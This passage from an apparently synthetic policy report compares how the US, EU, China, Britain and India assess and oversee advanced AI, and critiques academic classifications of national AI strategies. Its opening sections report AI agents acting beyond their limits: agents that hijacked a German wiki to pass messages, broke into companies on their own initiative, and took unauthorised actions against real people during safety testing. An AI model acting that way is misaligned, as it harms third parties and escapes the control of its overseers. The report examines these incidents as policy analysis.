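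OpenAI has filed one such report, about a separate episode in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission would not say when it received the report. The episode dates from the spring, so without that date outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported it promptly. The AI Office can demand documents and access to check what a company tells it, but the unit responsible had only 36 people when those powers took effect, according to The Next Web. The law is less clear about experimental models that a company never puts on the market.

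The incidents violate China's stated principle most clearly, because an agent that attacks a company on its own initiative is not under human control. The national safety framework suggests emergency shutdown for such cases, but it is voluntary, and the binding tests are for services open to the public. A Chinese laboratory whose model failed in the same way during an internal test would probably not have needed to submit it for those tests.

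The incidents raise the most doubt about the British standard, because the models had already been tested. Anthropic's checks before release had not detected misalignment this severe. Britain's AI Security Institute examines autonomous behaviour as well as hacking and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), but a model may behave differently outside a test. In a simulation of one incident that Anthropic built later, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. The company is unsure how well these results predict behaviour in the real world. A cautious tester would fail all three models, but would still have to persuade the developer to act.

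The institute has had this problem in its own tests. Nolan reports that in July two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations while institute staff were testing them. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. The staff had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off important safeguards. The institute is now sensibly adding network controls and live monitoring, acknowledging that a safety test can itself be unsafe.

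A standard of fair and dependable service applies much less to the incidents, because the agents did not discriminate against anyone or withdraw a service. India's committee would want such cases recorded in its incident database and people to be able to overrule the agents, but an Indian official can't impose either requirement on a laboratory in California.

By this standard, an American safety measure that summer failed more directly. In June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed licences to offer its two most capable models to foreigners. According to the University of Surrey, the company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled the models. The restriction was temporary, but a hospital in Nairobi that relied on one of them would have lost it overnight.

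### Acting when nobody knows the odds

All of these standards depend on someone being able to predict how a system will behave, and the incidents are a good reason to doubt that anyone can. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) address this problem in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, published on 4 December on the AI website of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They give their own views, not the OECD's.

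Officials face a risk when they can estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and uncertainty when they can't reliably estimate one or both. For example, they may know that AI helps with some hacking tasks but not how many more attacks will follow. If they act now, they may be relying on poor information, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first.

The article recommends a guide for policymakers that puts more weight on resilience than prediction. Governments would reduce weak points, limit how far harm can spread and keep the ability to change course. After the testing incidents, that might mean spending less time estimating when the next agent will escape and more time making sure a break-in at one company doesn't expose others. Some governments already do this. Britain is repairing its own software, and China's standards committee advises key sectors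 to be ready to switch to manual methods.

This is persuasive for break-ins, which companies can usually repair, but less so for harms that nobody can undo, such as the release of a dangerous pathogen. A regulator also can't use resilience to decide when to keep a model off the market, so a government could add it to any of the five standards but would still need one of them.

### A hiring system that works and discriminates

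Hiring software involves much less uncertainty, because anyone with the records can count whom it rejects. Suppose a program that ranks job applicants never crashes, follows its operators' instructions and resists every hacker, but consistently ranks women below equally qualified men.

| Central condition | Agents that break into companies | Reliable hiring software that discriminates |
| --- | --- | --- |
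| United States: no threat to national security | A security concern; review is optional | No failure |
| EU: meets legal requirements | A failure if the developer neglected its duties | A failure, but the AI Act's hiring rules start in December 2027 |
| China: people and the state keep control | A failure, mainly under voluntary guidance | Mostly passes, since people can correct it |
| Britain: tests find no dangerous ability | A failure, which the developer decides how to fix | Outside the institute's tests; a matter for equality law |
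| India, Brazil and African states: serves people fairly | Hardly covered, except in India's guidelines | A clear failure, though few AI rules on it bind companies |

The order of strictness changes almost completely. China's principle is the strictest on the agents but gives little reason to object to the hiring program, while the African Union's concern with bias applies to the program and largely not to the agents. Only the EU has detailed duties for both, and those duties are separate. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring software, report serious incidents under one article, and providers of the most advanced models report them under another, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025).

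The American result partly reflects the current administration's choice. Biden's 2023 order included measures against algorithmic discrimination, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. Trump's Justice Department has instead intervened in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on such discrimination, the law firm Pillsbury reports. A rejected applicant could still sue under older civil rights law. But if the program used a language model, an American procurement officer might see "ideological bias" in a correction that a European regulator would welcome.

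### Standards that fit together and standards that conflict

Several of these standards are compatible. A developer that tests a model thoroughly with Britain's institute will have much of the evidence that EU law requires. Testing a hiring program on Indian applicants could satisfy Indian officials without making the program less secure. Every government has a reason to want dangerous tests isolated from the internet, whatever it means by "safe". Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

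American and Chinese standards conflict directly on political content. China requires public chatbots to respect the Party's limits, while American testers check Chinese models for this and count it as a flaw. A company could sell different versions in the two countries, but no single version is likely to satisfy both. On 30 August, a commentary channel under the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV complained that the United States treats cheap, open Chinese models as "safety threats". It called for a scientific definition of safety that both sides could accept, according to ChinaTalk. The request is reasonable, but a shared definition would have to leave out ideology, which comes first in China's list of chatbot risks.

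Openness to inspection also conflicts with state secrecy. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that American agencies set the threshold for review through classified tests. The administration has not published the rest of the framework. Nolan's source said even the companies at the August briefing did not get clear definitions of "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". A developer that passes can't use the result to convince a European regulator or a Kenyan hospital, because neither can see what the test measured.

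Foreign testers may also get less access. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September without first giving it to the British institute, although similar American organisations had access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports British fears that only Washington would review frontier models in future. Britain later kept its access to other new models only after weeks of talks.

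Some of the secrecy is justified, because published hacking tests could help attackers and developers could train their models to pass them. But that doesn't justify hiding which kinds of model the rules cover or how officials choose who gets early access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that classified thresholds move decisions about access out of open politics. Officials could publish the rules and keep the test questions secret. China's standards committee did something similar for chatbots when it published the risk categories and pass marks but left each company to prepare its own questions.

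## Who is made responsible for oversight

A standard protects people only if somebody checks that AI systems meet it and can act when they don't. Governments disagree about who that should be. The main candidates are the developer, the organisation that uses the system, a regulator, a security agency and an international body.

### The case for each candidate

The Trump administration leaves most oversight of AI models to their developers. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the September accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Developers know the most about their own models, can run experiments before anyone outside the company knows a model exists, and can fix faults as well as warn about them. One objection to relying on them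 is that a developer loses money whenever it finds a reason to delay.

The organisation that uses an AI system sees how it affects people. A hospital may notice that its scan-reading software does badly on older patients, and can stop using it immediately. But the hospital can't tell whether the underlying model would also help someone make a nerve agent, and it has no authority over other hospitals that use the same software.

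A regulator can compare companies, investigate complaints and impose penalties, usually under published rules that a court can review. It may also abuse that power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns against holding models "hostage for political concessions", for example by making a developer explain why its model's answers conflict with federal policy. This is plausible, because Chinese regulators already keep chatbots off the market over their political content.

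Security agencies know things about hackers and weapons that they can't share with a company or a civilian regulator. Under the White House order of June 2026, the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work on the hacking threshold, while the civilian standards body NIST is only consulted through the Commerce Department. But secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to catch mistakes. The Congressional Research Service adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers to those systems.

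An international body could test a model once and share the results with every government, which would help countries like Zambia that can't afford their own testers. American and Chinese officials might also trust its results more than each other's. But it would need access to models that companies and security agencies guard closely. The closest existing body is the EU's AI Office, which has authority across 27 countries because they share a legislature and a court.

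### Four jobs

Different bodies can share oversight because it involves at least four jobs. For example, if a new model is unusually good at hacking, someone has to discover that, and someone has to decide whether to release the model and to whom. After the release, someone has to monitor how people use it and how it behaves. If it breaks into a water company's network, someone has to disconnect systems and warn other companies.

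Monitoring is easy to neglect because officials may assume that a model they have tested will stay the same. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press notes that further training can change what a model can do while using very little computing power. A rule that covers only models above a computing threshold can therefore miss the change. The article recommends combining any such threshold with tests for dangerous abilities, checks for later changes and incident reporting.

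The table shows who does each job for advanced models and the services built on them, as of early December 2026. It covers only measures aimed at AI, except where it mentions other laws, so general rules on computer security or faulty products may add duties.

| Government | Finding the danger | Deciding on release | Watching the model in use | Responding to an incident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
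| United States | Voluntary: developers submit models to federal testers. Binding: California requires published safety frameworks | Developers decide, with no general licence. Binding: export controls, when officials use them | Voluntary: in-house monitoring teams by the end of 2026 | Binding: reports under California law, and New York law from January 2027 |
| China | Binding: security assessments for influential public services. Voluntary: tests for extreme risks | Binding: those services must register with the internet regulator | Binding: providers answer for output. Voluntary: real-time monitoring of risks | Voluntary: incident reports and emergency controls under the national framework |
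| EU | Binding: developers of the most advanced models assess systemic risks | Developers decide. Binding: outside checks on some products, such as medical software, from August 2028 | Binding: the AI Office can demand documents and access | Binding: developers report serious incidents, and the AI Office can order them to reduce risks |
| Britain | Voluntary: developers submit models to the AI Security Institute | Developers decide | Voluntary: ministers ask developers to be open about risks | Voluntary: ministers ask for quick reports. A bill would bind hospitals and utilities |
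| India | Voluntary: developers' safeguards and tests by the AI Safety Institute | Developers decide, with no general licence | Binding: regulators apply existing laws. Voluntary: people able to overrule AI | Voluntary: a proposed database for reports without penalties |

Governments leave the decision to release a model to developers more often than any other oversight task. Of the five governments, only China's is routinely involved before a company can launch a public chatbot, and it mostly checks the chatbot's output. The EU has binding duties in every column, but it still lets a company release a frontier model without approval.

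Responding to problems is the least developed part of oversight. Trump's June order told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for information about AI-related security flaws, but the Congressional Research Service found that the department hadn't specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget. The British response team and the Indian database were also still plans when officials last described them.

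### Four types of state in 2020

Researchers were classifying governments by their role in AI well before any of these arrangements existed. The two best-known classifications use documents from before ChatGPT's release, so they are now mainly useful as history.

Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022), in *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, covered the strategies of 22 countries and the EU as of the end of 2020. The sample excludes Britain, which had no official strategy by then, and India. The researchers and their assistants marked 1,829 policy measures by hand and sorted them into nine kinds, such as direct regulation, public investment, new institutions and quality labels.

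They also defined four types of state:

| | Mainly promotes AI | Mainly contains its risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State intervenes a lot | Entrepreneurial | Regulatory |
| State intervenes little | Market-oriented | Self-regulation-promoting |

Each type of state should favour certain measures. A regulatory state, for example, should have many laws, oversight bodies and schemes for collecting data. Each strategy got a score from 0 to 1 for how closely it matched each type, and a score above 0.5 meant the strategy fit that type more than it didn't.

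Thirteen strategies matched the entrepreneurial type and thirteen the regulatory type. Ten of them matched both, including China's and Germany's. The United States weakly matched the market-oriented (0.58) and self-regulation-promoting (0.57) types. Djeffal and colleagues concluded that the main divide was between active and passive governments. Most of the active ones planned both to promote AI and to regulate it, so a government does not have to choose between the two.

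Some of the scores are hard to believe, though. The EU scored only 0.51 as a regulatory state, while Indonesia scored highest, at 0.90. Every measure counted equally, so a plan for an advisory board could add as much to a score as a law with heavy fines. The EU also hadn't yet proposed the AI Act.

Djeffal and colleagues assessed "public responsibility" separately, by looking for measures that address AI's effects on society. They distinguished two approaches. In traditional technology assessment, officials flag a problem and leave it to the ordinary political process. In "responsible research and innovation", officials take specific steps, involve the people affected and try to steer the technology towards social goals.

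Only 400 of the 1,829 measures, about 22 percent, referred to responsibility, and 311 of those took the more active approach. About 5 percent of all measures gave affected people a say, and China, Japan and Russia had almost no such measures.

A government's type was a poor predictor of how much it wrote about responsibility. Responsibility here mostly means acknowledging AI's effects, so a government could score well without deciding who must act when a system fails.

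### Thirteen functions and three roles

Papyshev and Yarime (2023), in *The state’s role in governing artificial intelligence*, studied 31 national strategies from 2017 to 2021. They marked everything the governments planned to do, found thirteen functions, and grouped these into three roles:

| Role | Functions |
| --- | --- |
| Development | Research, AI in public services, digital infrastructure, national challenges such as healthcare |
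| Control | Ethics, regulation, data, national security |
| Promotion | Skills and talent, support for companies, public awareness, international cooperation, financial support |

"Control" here roughly means regulation and protection from risks, not people's ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system. It is an imprecise measure even of regulation, because "data" includes opening public data sets to developers and "national security" includes investing in military AI. A government would therefore score higher on control if it bought AI for its army.

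Papyshev and Yarime combined this reading with topic modelling, a statistical method for finding words that tend to occur in the same documents. They used latent Dirichlet allocation, which treats each topic as a list of words with probabilities and each document as a mixture of topics.

Suppose there are only two words, "law" and "laboratory". In topic A, 60 percent of the words are "law", and in topic B only 10 percent are. If a strategy takes 30 percent of its words from topic A and 70 percent from topic B, about a quarter of its words should be "law":

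0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25

The program works backwards from the word counts of all the documents, searching for topics and mixtures that would make those counts likely. A person then reads the word lists and names the topics, perhaps "regulation" for A and "research" for B. The program doesn't account for meaning, so "we need no new law" adds as much to topic A as "we need a new law".

Researchers also have to choose the number of topics. Papyshev and Yarime chose three, partly because larger numbers were harder to interpret, and gave the topics the same names as their three roles. These choices make the two methods less independent than they seem.

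The final placing was based on the average of the two results. Lithuania, for example, scored 40 percent for promotion based on its functions and 35 percent based on its topics, an average of 37.5 percent. Its average for control was 34.5 percent, so it was placed under promotion by a margin of three percentage points.

The "development" category included China, Japan, South Korea, Russia and several former Soviet bloc countries. The "control" category included most of the EU countries in the sample, along with Norway, Mexico and Uruguay. The "promotion" category included Britain, the United States, India, Singapore and Australia.

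### Placings that no longer hold

South Korea has moved furthest from its place in Papyshev and Yarime's scheme. They put it in the development group, but it has had a binding but mild AI law since January 2026. Their classification of China is now only half right, because China has had binding chatbot rules since 2023. Djeffal and colleagues' description of China as both entrepreneurial and regulatory now fits better.

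The EU's weak regulatory score is clearly out of date. The description of France as a state that promotes self-regulation is also out of date, since French companies now have to obey the AI Act. Japan still fits its old profile as an entrepreneurial state that favors self-regulation, because its 2025 law has no penalties.

Britain and India still rely mostly on voluntary measures for advanced AI, so "promotion" remains a fair label for both, though that may change in India, where officials are considering a law. The American classifications describe federal policy on paper fairly well, but leave out the binding state laws and the administration's intervention against Anthropic in June 2026.

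### Why some governments centralise

*Destined for Balance* (Sun and Chen, 2025) examines why some governments concentrate authority over AI while others spread it among local governments, companies and researchers. Sun and Chen, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared eight countries using qualitative comparative analysis. This method looks for combinations of conditions that regularly accompany an outcome, and it suits small samples.

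The study considered three conditions: income per person, AI research capacity and ethical risk. It measured decentralisation by counting national and local AI policies, open models and data sets, and developer communities, and by adding an index of how active companies, universities and civil society were. It then converted all of these measures to scores from 0 to 1.

China came out as the most decentralised country and Russia as the least:

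| Country | Strong AI research | Decentralised governance | Smaller of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| United States | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Germany | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| France | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Brazil | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| India | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Singapore | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Russia | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Total | 3.38 | 3.76 | 2.91 |

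Sun and Chen tested whether strong research leads to decentralisation by dividing the total of the last column by the total for research. The result, called consistency, was 2.91 ÷ 3.38, or 0.86. It would be 1 if every country were at least as decentralised as its research was strong.

That looks respectable, but with eight countries, a single case can change the result a lot. Without Singapore, consistency would rise to 0.95, and without China it would fall to 0.82. China's score is also the most doubtful. Chinese provinces and cities have their own AI policies, and Chinese companies publish many open models, but the central government can still keep a chatbot off the market. The measure mostly captures how many bodies take part, and captures little about which of them makes the final decision.

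Sun and Chen concluded that rich countries with strong research tend to decentralise, while countries with weak research tend to centralise if they also have either high incomes or high ethical risk. When they raised the consistency threshold from 0.80 to 0.85, the centralisation finding held, but the decentralisation finding held only for countries that also had high ethical risk. They accept that the decentralisation finding isn't robust.

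Income explains less than the paper suggests, because seven of the eight countries count as more rich than poor. Its measure of ethical risk is also odd, since it includes the gap between men's and women's internet use.

The finding about weak research is the most plausible. A government with few strong AI companies has fewer partners to share the work with, so it may turn to bodies it already controls. In Russia, for example, the state-owned bank Sberbank took a leading role in drafting the national AI roadmap. If this explanation is right, governments may be choosing overseers mainly for their ability to build AI, which is a poor guide to how well they would oversee it.

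### Whether voluntary oversight fails

Critics of voluntary oversight expect companies to cooperate only until it costs them something. The evidence differs a good deal between the four jobs.

Voluntary arrangements have done best at finding dangers. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the American testing centre CAISI examine models before release, and the James Madison Institute reports that many other leading developers later agreed to do the same. Britain's institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities through similar cooperation. Companies have a reason to take part because they get expert testing and can fix problems before launch. But the early American agreements didn't cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the results, and pre-release tests didn't reveal how recklessly some models would behave in 2026.

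The record on release decisions is much worse, and in the most important case, that of Claude Fable 5, the government abandoned the voluntary approach. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. According to the Cato Institute, Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials, who had assured the company that it was safe. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* recounts that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then reportedly told officials that his company's researchers had shown Fable 5 could identify flaws. The government imposed export controls without publishing an expert evaluation.

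Another private company had therefore found the problem that the official process had apparently missed. Anthropic had to negotiate privately with the White House to get the controls lifted. Later that month, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI agreed to initially limit access to its GPT-5.6 models to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

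Trump's June order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing, and NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) adds that any regulation would have to come from Congress. Yet critics on both sides of American politics think licensing has arrived anyway, including the libertarian Cato Institute and the left-leaning Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

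The administration had still not published its testing framework by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers as an unanswered question. Under an ordinary licensing law, developers would at least know what they had to prove and have a decision they could appeal.

This episode is evidence against relying on goodwill alone, but it doesn't show that companies refuse to cooperate. Anthropic had submitted its model, and OpenAI limited its release when officials pressed it to. There was no rule for what happens when the developer and the government disagree.

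Voluntary incident reporting is hard to evaluate. Developers disclosed several of the 2026 break-ins themselves, but California and the EU already required reports of some serious incidents, so nobody knows what the companies would have disclosed without those laws.

There is also little evidence that binding oversight works better. The AI Office has had its powers over frontier models for only four months, and China's binding tests don't cover agents that a company uses internally. Binding rules can also be short-lived. In September 2023 the White House (2023) called companies' voluntary promises "an important bridge to government action". Biden's executive order followed within seven weeks, but Trump cancelled it less than fifteen months later.

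The September 2026 accord may follow the same course or become firmer. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering turning it into binding regulation. The outside auditors that the companies have promised to hire will cost them very little, so a better test of the voluntary approach will come when an auditor advises one of them to delay a profitable model, which none of their dated commitments covers.

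## Whether governments are converging, in words and in practice

Researchers disagree about whether governments that assign oversight so differently are still growing more alike. Some see American, European and Chinese blocs forming, while others expect most governments to end up with similar policies. Sceptics doubt that the strategies reveal much about what governments do.

The argument that countries are forming blocs rests on markets and power. A country that rents its computing from American companies has a reason to keep its rules acceptable to them, and one whose firms sell to Europe has a reason to copy the AI Act. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, describes the field in roughly this way, with the United States, China, the EU and the "middle powers" as the main actors.

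The case for convergence is that every government faces the same technology, and late starters read earlier strategies before writing their own. The country they copy need not be rich. *AI's shadow global governance*, in Arab News, points out that much of the developing world is emulating India's digital identity and payments system. Turbov (2026), of Cambridge's Bennett School, argues that talk of a race between the United States and China obscures a more decentralized system, in which many forums work on the same problems without demanding identical rules.

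Sceptics argue that it is easy for a minister to write that AI should be ethical, but enforcing that costs money and annoys companies.

### Seventy-four strategies

Faveri and Bhasin's study of August 2026 is the most direct test of convergence. They began with the 95 countries that had a strategy and dropped those whose text they couldn't obtain or that had not published it in English. They counted each updated strategy separately. This gave them 74 national strategies, which they compared with each other and with three regional ones, from the EU, the African Union and the Nordic and Baltic countries.

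It's unclear how many countries the 74 documents cover. The researchers write that they excluded 11 strategies because of language and ten because the text was inaccessible, which would leave exactly 74 countries with one document each. But their appendix marks 20 countries' strategies as non-English, which would mean about 65 countries and nine updated strategies. If the appendix is right, the sample is missing much of Latin America, including Argentina, Chile and Colombia.

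Faveri and Bhasin read the strategies for recurring ideas and turned these into a list of codes. They then reread each strategy and copied out the passage that supported each code. The codes cover goals (what a government wants), approaches (how it plans to get there) and principles (the values it promises to respect).

| Theme | Type | Strategies that include it, out of 74 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support for AI research | Approach | 71 |
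| Ethical use of AI | Principle | 68 |
| Building national capacity | Goal | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | Goal | 59 |
| Human rights | Goal | 23 |
| National security | Goal | 15 |

Fewer than 30 strategies propose public consultation, and fewer than 30 focus on laws and regulation. Faveri and Bhasin conclude that governments agree on economic aims and general ethical language but differ on the commitments that would give that language force. They warn of "ethics washing", meaning ethical promises with little to support them.

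That seems broadly right, although the figure for human rights probably overstates the gap. It covers only governments that made rights a goal. The codebook has a separate code for upholding rights as a principle, so a government that aimed for growth and promised to respect rights could be missing from the 23.

The codebook is much less useful on safety. Three codes mention it: "Ensure Safety and Security", "Safe and Responsible AI" and "Addresses Safety and Ethical Risks". Each combines safety with something else, and Faveri and Bhasin don't discuss how often any of them came up. There is no code for loss of control, human oversight or misuse. Since they built the codebook from the strategies they read, few of those strategies can have discussed these subjects at length, though a passage on human oversight may have been coded as "human-centric". They suggest that future researchers add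 safety frameworks to the codebook.

The study can't show whether governments are converging on loss of control, the danger that most divides them. The main documents are better evidence, because officials or drafters in China, the EU, India and Britain have all named this danger since 2024. That looks like convergence, but among only a few governments, and of these only the EU makes companies assess the risk.

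### Agreement through shared silence

Two governments can agree by both leaving something out. Suppose a share *p* of strategies includes a theme, and someone picks two strategies at random. The chance that both include the theme is about *p* × *p*, and the chance that both omit it is about (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*). The two strategies therefore match with a probability of about:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

For ethical use, *p* is 68 ÷ 74, or 0.92. The same calculation for three of Faveri and Bhasin's themes gives:

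| Theme | Both include it | Both omit it | Total agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethical use as a principle | 84% | 1% | 85% |
| Human rights as a goal | 10% | 47% | 57% |
| National security as a goal | 4% | 64% | 68% |

Pairs of strategies agree more often on national security than on human rights, even though fewer governments mention national security. In over nine-tenths of the pairs that agree on national security, neither strategy mentions it. Some of these governments may simply have put their security plans in another document.

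The formula also never gives less than 50 percent, even for a theme that splits governments exactly in half. If none of the 74 strategies mentioned loss of control, the formula would give 100 percent agreement on it. "Convergence" is therefore a fair word for ethical use and support for research, which nearly all the strategies address, but it is misleading for themes that most governments have not addressed.

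### Counting by year

Convergence requires governments to start further apart and move closer, so similarity at one moment isn't enough to show it. To look for movement, Faveri and Bhasin counted how many of each year's strategies contained a given theme and charted the counts.

Counting how many strategies mention a theme each year can mislead, because the number of strategies varies a lot. The sample has 18 from 2019, nine from 2020, six from 2023 and 12 from 2024. If exactly a third of each year's strategies mentioned a theme, the totals would be six, three, two and four. A chart of those totals would show a fall and then a partial recovery, although the share never changed.

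Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge that the totals can mislead. They avoided percentages because some years have so few strategies that a single document would swing the result. Pooling the years into two periods would mostly fix this, since the sample has 35 strategies up to 2020 and 39 after.

Pooling wouldn't fix the other problem, which is that different countries publish in different years. If mostly European governments wrote the early strategies and mostly African governments wrote the later ones, a theme could become more common without any government changing its position. A better test is to compare a government's first strategy with its second, which the updated strategies in the sample would allow for a few countries. There is good evidence that strategies resemble each other, but until someone runs this test, the evidence for Faveri and Bhasin's view that convergence sped up after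 2020 is weak.

### Three regions

Faveri and Bhasin found that regional and national strategies matched most closely in Africa, where only two national goals were missing from the African Union's strategy. They suggest that governments with few AI specialists used that strategy as a template.

The African Union's strategy, adopted in July 2024, may have influenced Kenya's, which was published in March 2025. That explanation is less convincing for Nigeria, whose draft appeared only a month after the African Union's strategy was adopted, and the regional strategy could not have influenced any national strategy older than itself. The same foreign models or advisers could also have shaped both the regional and national strategies. And a regional strategy that covers nearly everything will match almost any national one.

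In the EU, national governments match the European Commission on economic ambition, skills and regulation. They set goals on human rights and national security more often than the Commission, but write less about diversity and inclusion. The Commission's current plan dates from April 2025, so the Irish and Italian strategies of 2024 can't have followed it. National strategies are also a poor guide to the EU's influence on its members, because members have to apply the AI Act regardless of their strategies.

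The Nordic and Baltic governments share ethical and democratic values but only about ten approaches for acting on them. Faveri and Bhasin describe the region's strategy as closer to a declaration of values than to a working plan.

### Four clusters instead of three blocs

*How countries write their AI futures*, by Antoine and Chalmers, published in LSE Business Review in May 2026, looked for blocs among 56 national strategies. If blocs existed, American allies would write like the United States, and a recognisable group of countries would write like China. The analysis scored each country's most recent strategy on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. It scored the meaning of the text rather than counting keywords, so two governments could score alike while using different words.

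They then combined the scores into two measures. "Governance orientation" compares the weight of ethics and regulation with that of growth and innovation. "Functional emphasis" is the weight of themes about delivering results (growth, innovation, public services and data).

To find groups, they used clustering, a family of methods that treats each document as a point and puts nearby points together. Suppose there were only two themes, ethics and growth, each scored from 0 to 10, and three strategies scored (8, 2), (7, 3) and (2, 9). The distance between the first two is

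√((8 − 7)² + (2 − 3)²) ≈ 1.4

while the first and third are about 9.2 apart. A program would put the first two together and leave the third by itself. With eight themes, the program adds up eight squared differences instead of two.

Antoine and Chalmers found four clusters:

| Cluster | Some of its members |
| --- | --- |
| Growth-oriented, with climate and data | United States, Britain, Australia, Ireland, Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Italy, Sweden, Bangladesh, Brazil, Colombia, Ethiopia |
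| Balanced, leaning towards ethics and regulation (the largest) | France, Germany, Canada, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Mexico, Malaysia, New Zealand |
| Balanced, leaning towards the economy and public services | China, India, Japan, Singapore, Argentina, Estonia, Greece, Lithuania, Peru |
| Little emphasis on any theme | Finland, Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

EU members are spread across all four clusters, and China shares one with India and Japan, neither of which is usually seen as following China's lead. Antoine and Chalmers conclude that dividing countries into three blocs is a poor guide to what governments emphasise.

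The analysis is persuasive about what the strategies emphasise. But the idea that governments form blocs is mostly about rules, which can be hidden when countries are grouped by the text of their strategies. Germany and Italy are in different clusters although the AI Act binds both, while Japan and China share a cluster although China's rules are far stricter. None of the eight themes is safety or security, so two governments with opposite views on testing frontier models could be in the same cluster.

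The method has weaknesses. Growth and innovation count in both measures, so a few extra pages on start-ups would shift a country's position on both. Many clustering programs also divide any set of points into groups, even if the points are spread evenly, and the article gives no figures for how clearly these four groups are separated.

A country's position on the map also depends on which document is used, so it can change even when the government's views have not. Antoine and Chalmers used America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which covers subjects from power lines to exports. They note that the administration's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would put the United States elsewhere on the map. That text is short and mainly asks Congress for particular laws, so it says less about data and delivering public services, and a larger share of it concerns regulation.

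*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gets around this by comparing everything that eight jurisdictions had in force on a fixed date. It finds that the EU and South Korea have built their policies around a comprehensive AI law, while Singapore and Japan rely more on guidance. Antoine and Chalmers' clusters fit these pairings reasonably well, since they group South Korea with France and Germany, and Japan with Singapore. China fits worst, because it shares a cluster with Japan but its binding rules on platforms, content and data have no counterpart elsewhere in the cluster.

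### How earlier groupings aged

Researchers began using computers to sort national AI strategies soon after there were enough to compare. Golpayegani and colleagues describe a pioneering study that grouped 12 of the earliest strategies, in which leadership was a prominent theme. In 2023, a team at George Mason University ran a topic model on 213 documents from 54 countries. GMU AI Strategies (2023) reported that governments had no single grand strategy but were combining similar elements in different proportions.

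Radu (2026) compared 25 strategies by hand in *Charting the AI Landscape* and largely confirmed that finding. Nearly all the strategies favour innovation, but they differ on subsidies, technical standards and whether to consider environmental impact.

Sorting countries into named groups has worked less well. In *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2023) rated plans as high, medium or low on six attributes, such as data management, and grouped countries with similar ratings. *The quest for national AI success across the globe* tried to link such clusters to how well countries were doing in AI. It described Western governments, "with the U.S. leading", as largely focused on the dangers of AI, and China as making very little effort to limit harm.

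A reader who relied on that description would not have expected China's binding chatbot rules or Trump's cancellation of Biden's testing requirement. India's grouping also differs between studies. Papyshev and Yarime put it with Britain and the United States, whereas Antoine and Chalmers put it with China. The two studies measured different things, so India itself may not have changed.

### Strategies as promises

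*Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) examines how the argument is built in each of a set of official documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, nearly all published between 2017 and 2020. It treats a strategy as something closer to a promise, which can help bring about the future it describes, whereas the studies above all treat a strategy as a description of what a government thinks.

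The German, French, American and Chinese governments nearly always made the same argument. They described AI as a historic upheaval that is coming whatever anyone does. They said that adopting it is necessary because other countries are racing ahead, and that the nation needs its leaders to steer because the outcome is uncertain. Their goals differed. German officials promised ethical AI for industry, French officials promised a humanist project, the Trump administration promised to free American workers and companies, and Chinese planners wanted early warning of threats to social stability.

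Bareis and Katzenbach think such stories have consequences because governments attach money and rules to them. If a minister announces a national supercomputer, a university might hire researchers to use it and a company might open an office nearby. A few years later, people would depend on the project, and cancelling it would be embarrassing and expensive. Leaders who make bold promises are then "on the spot to deliver".

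This would explain why strategies can be so similar while policies differ. The shared story justifies acting, and each government then acts on its own version. The story also helps explain why strategies give so little space to the danger of building AI too quickly, since slowing down doesn't look like an option if AI is inevitable. Bareis and Katzenbach complain that governments add to the hype "instead of acting as critical watchdogs".

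They have less evidence on whether the promises work, because they analysed texts, not spending. They accept that resistance or a change of government can stop a plan. Finding out how often that happens requires looking at what governments did afterwards.

### What auditors and surveys found

State auditors are better placed than most to check what governments do in practice, because they can ask ministries for records. Between May 2024 and December 2025, the audit offices of 12 countries, most of them in Europe, asked their governments the same questions about AI. They published the results in March 2026 as EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI*.

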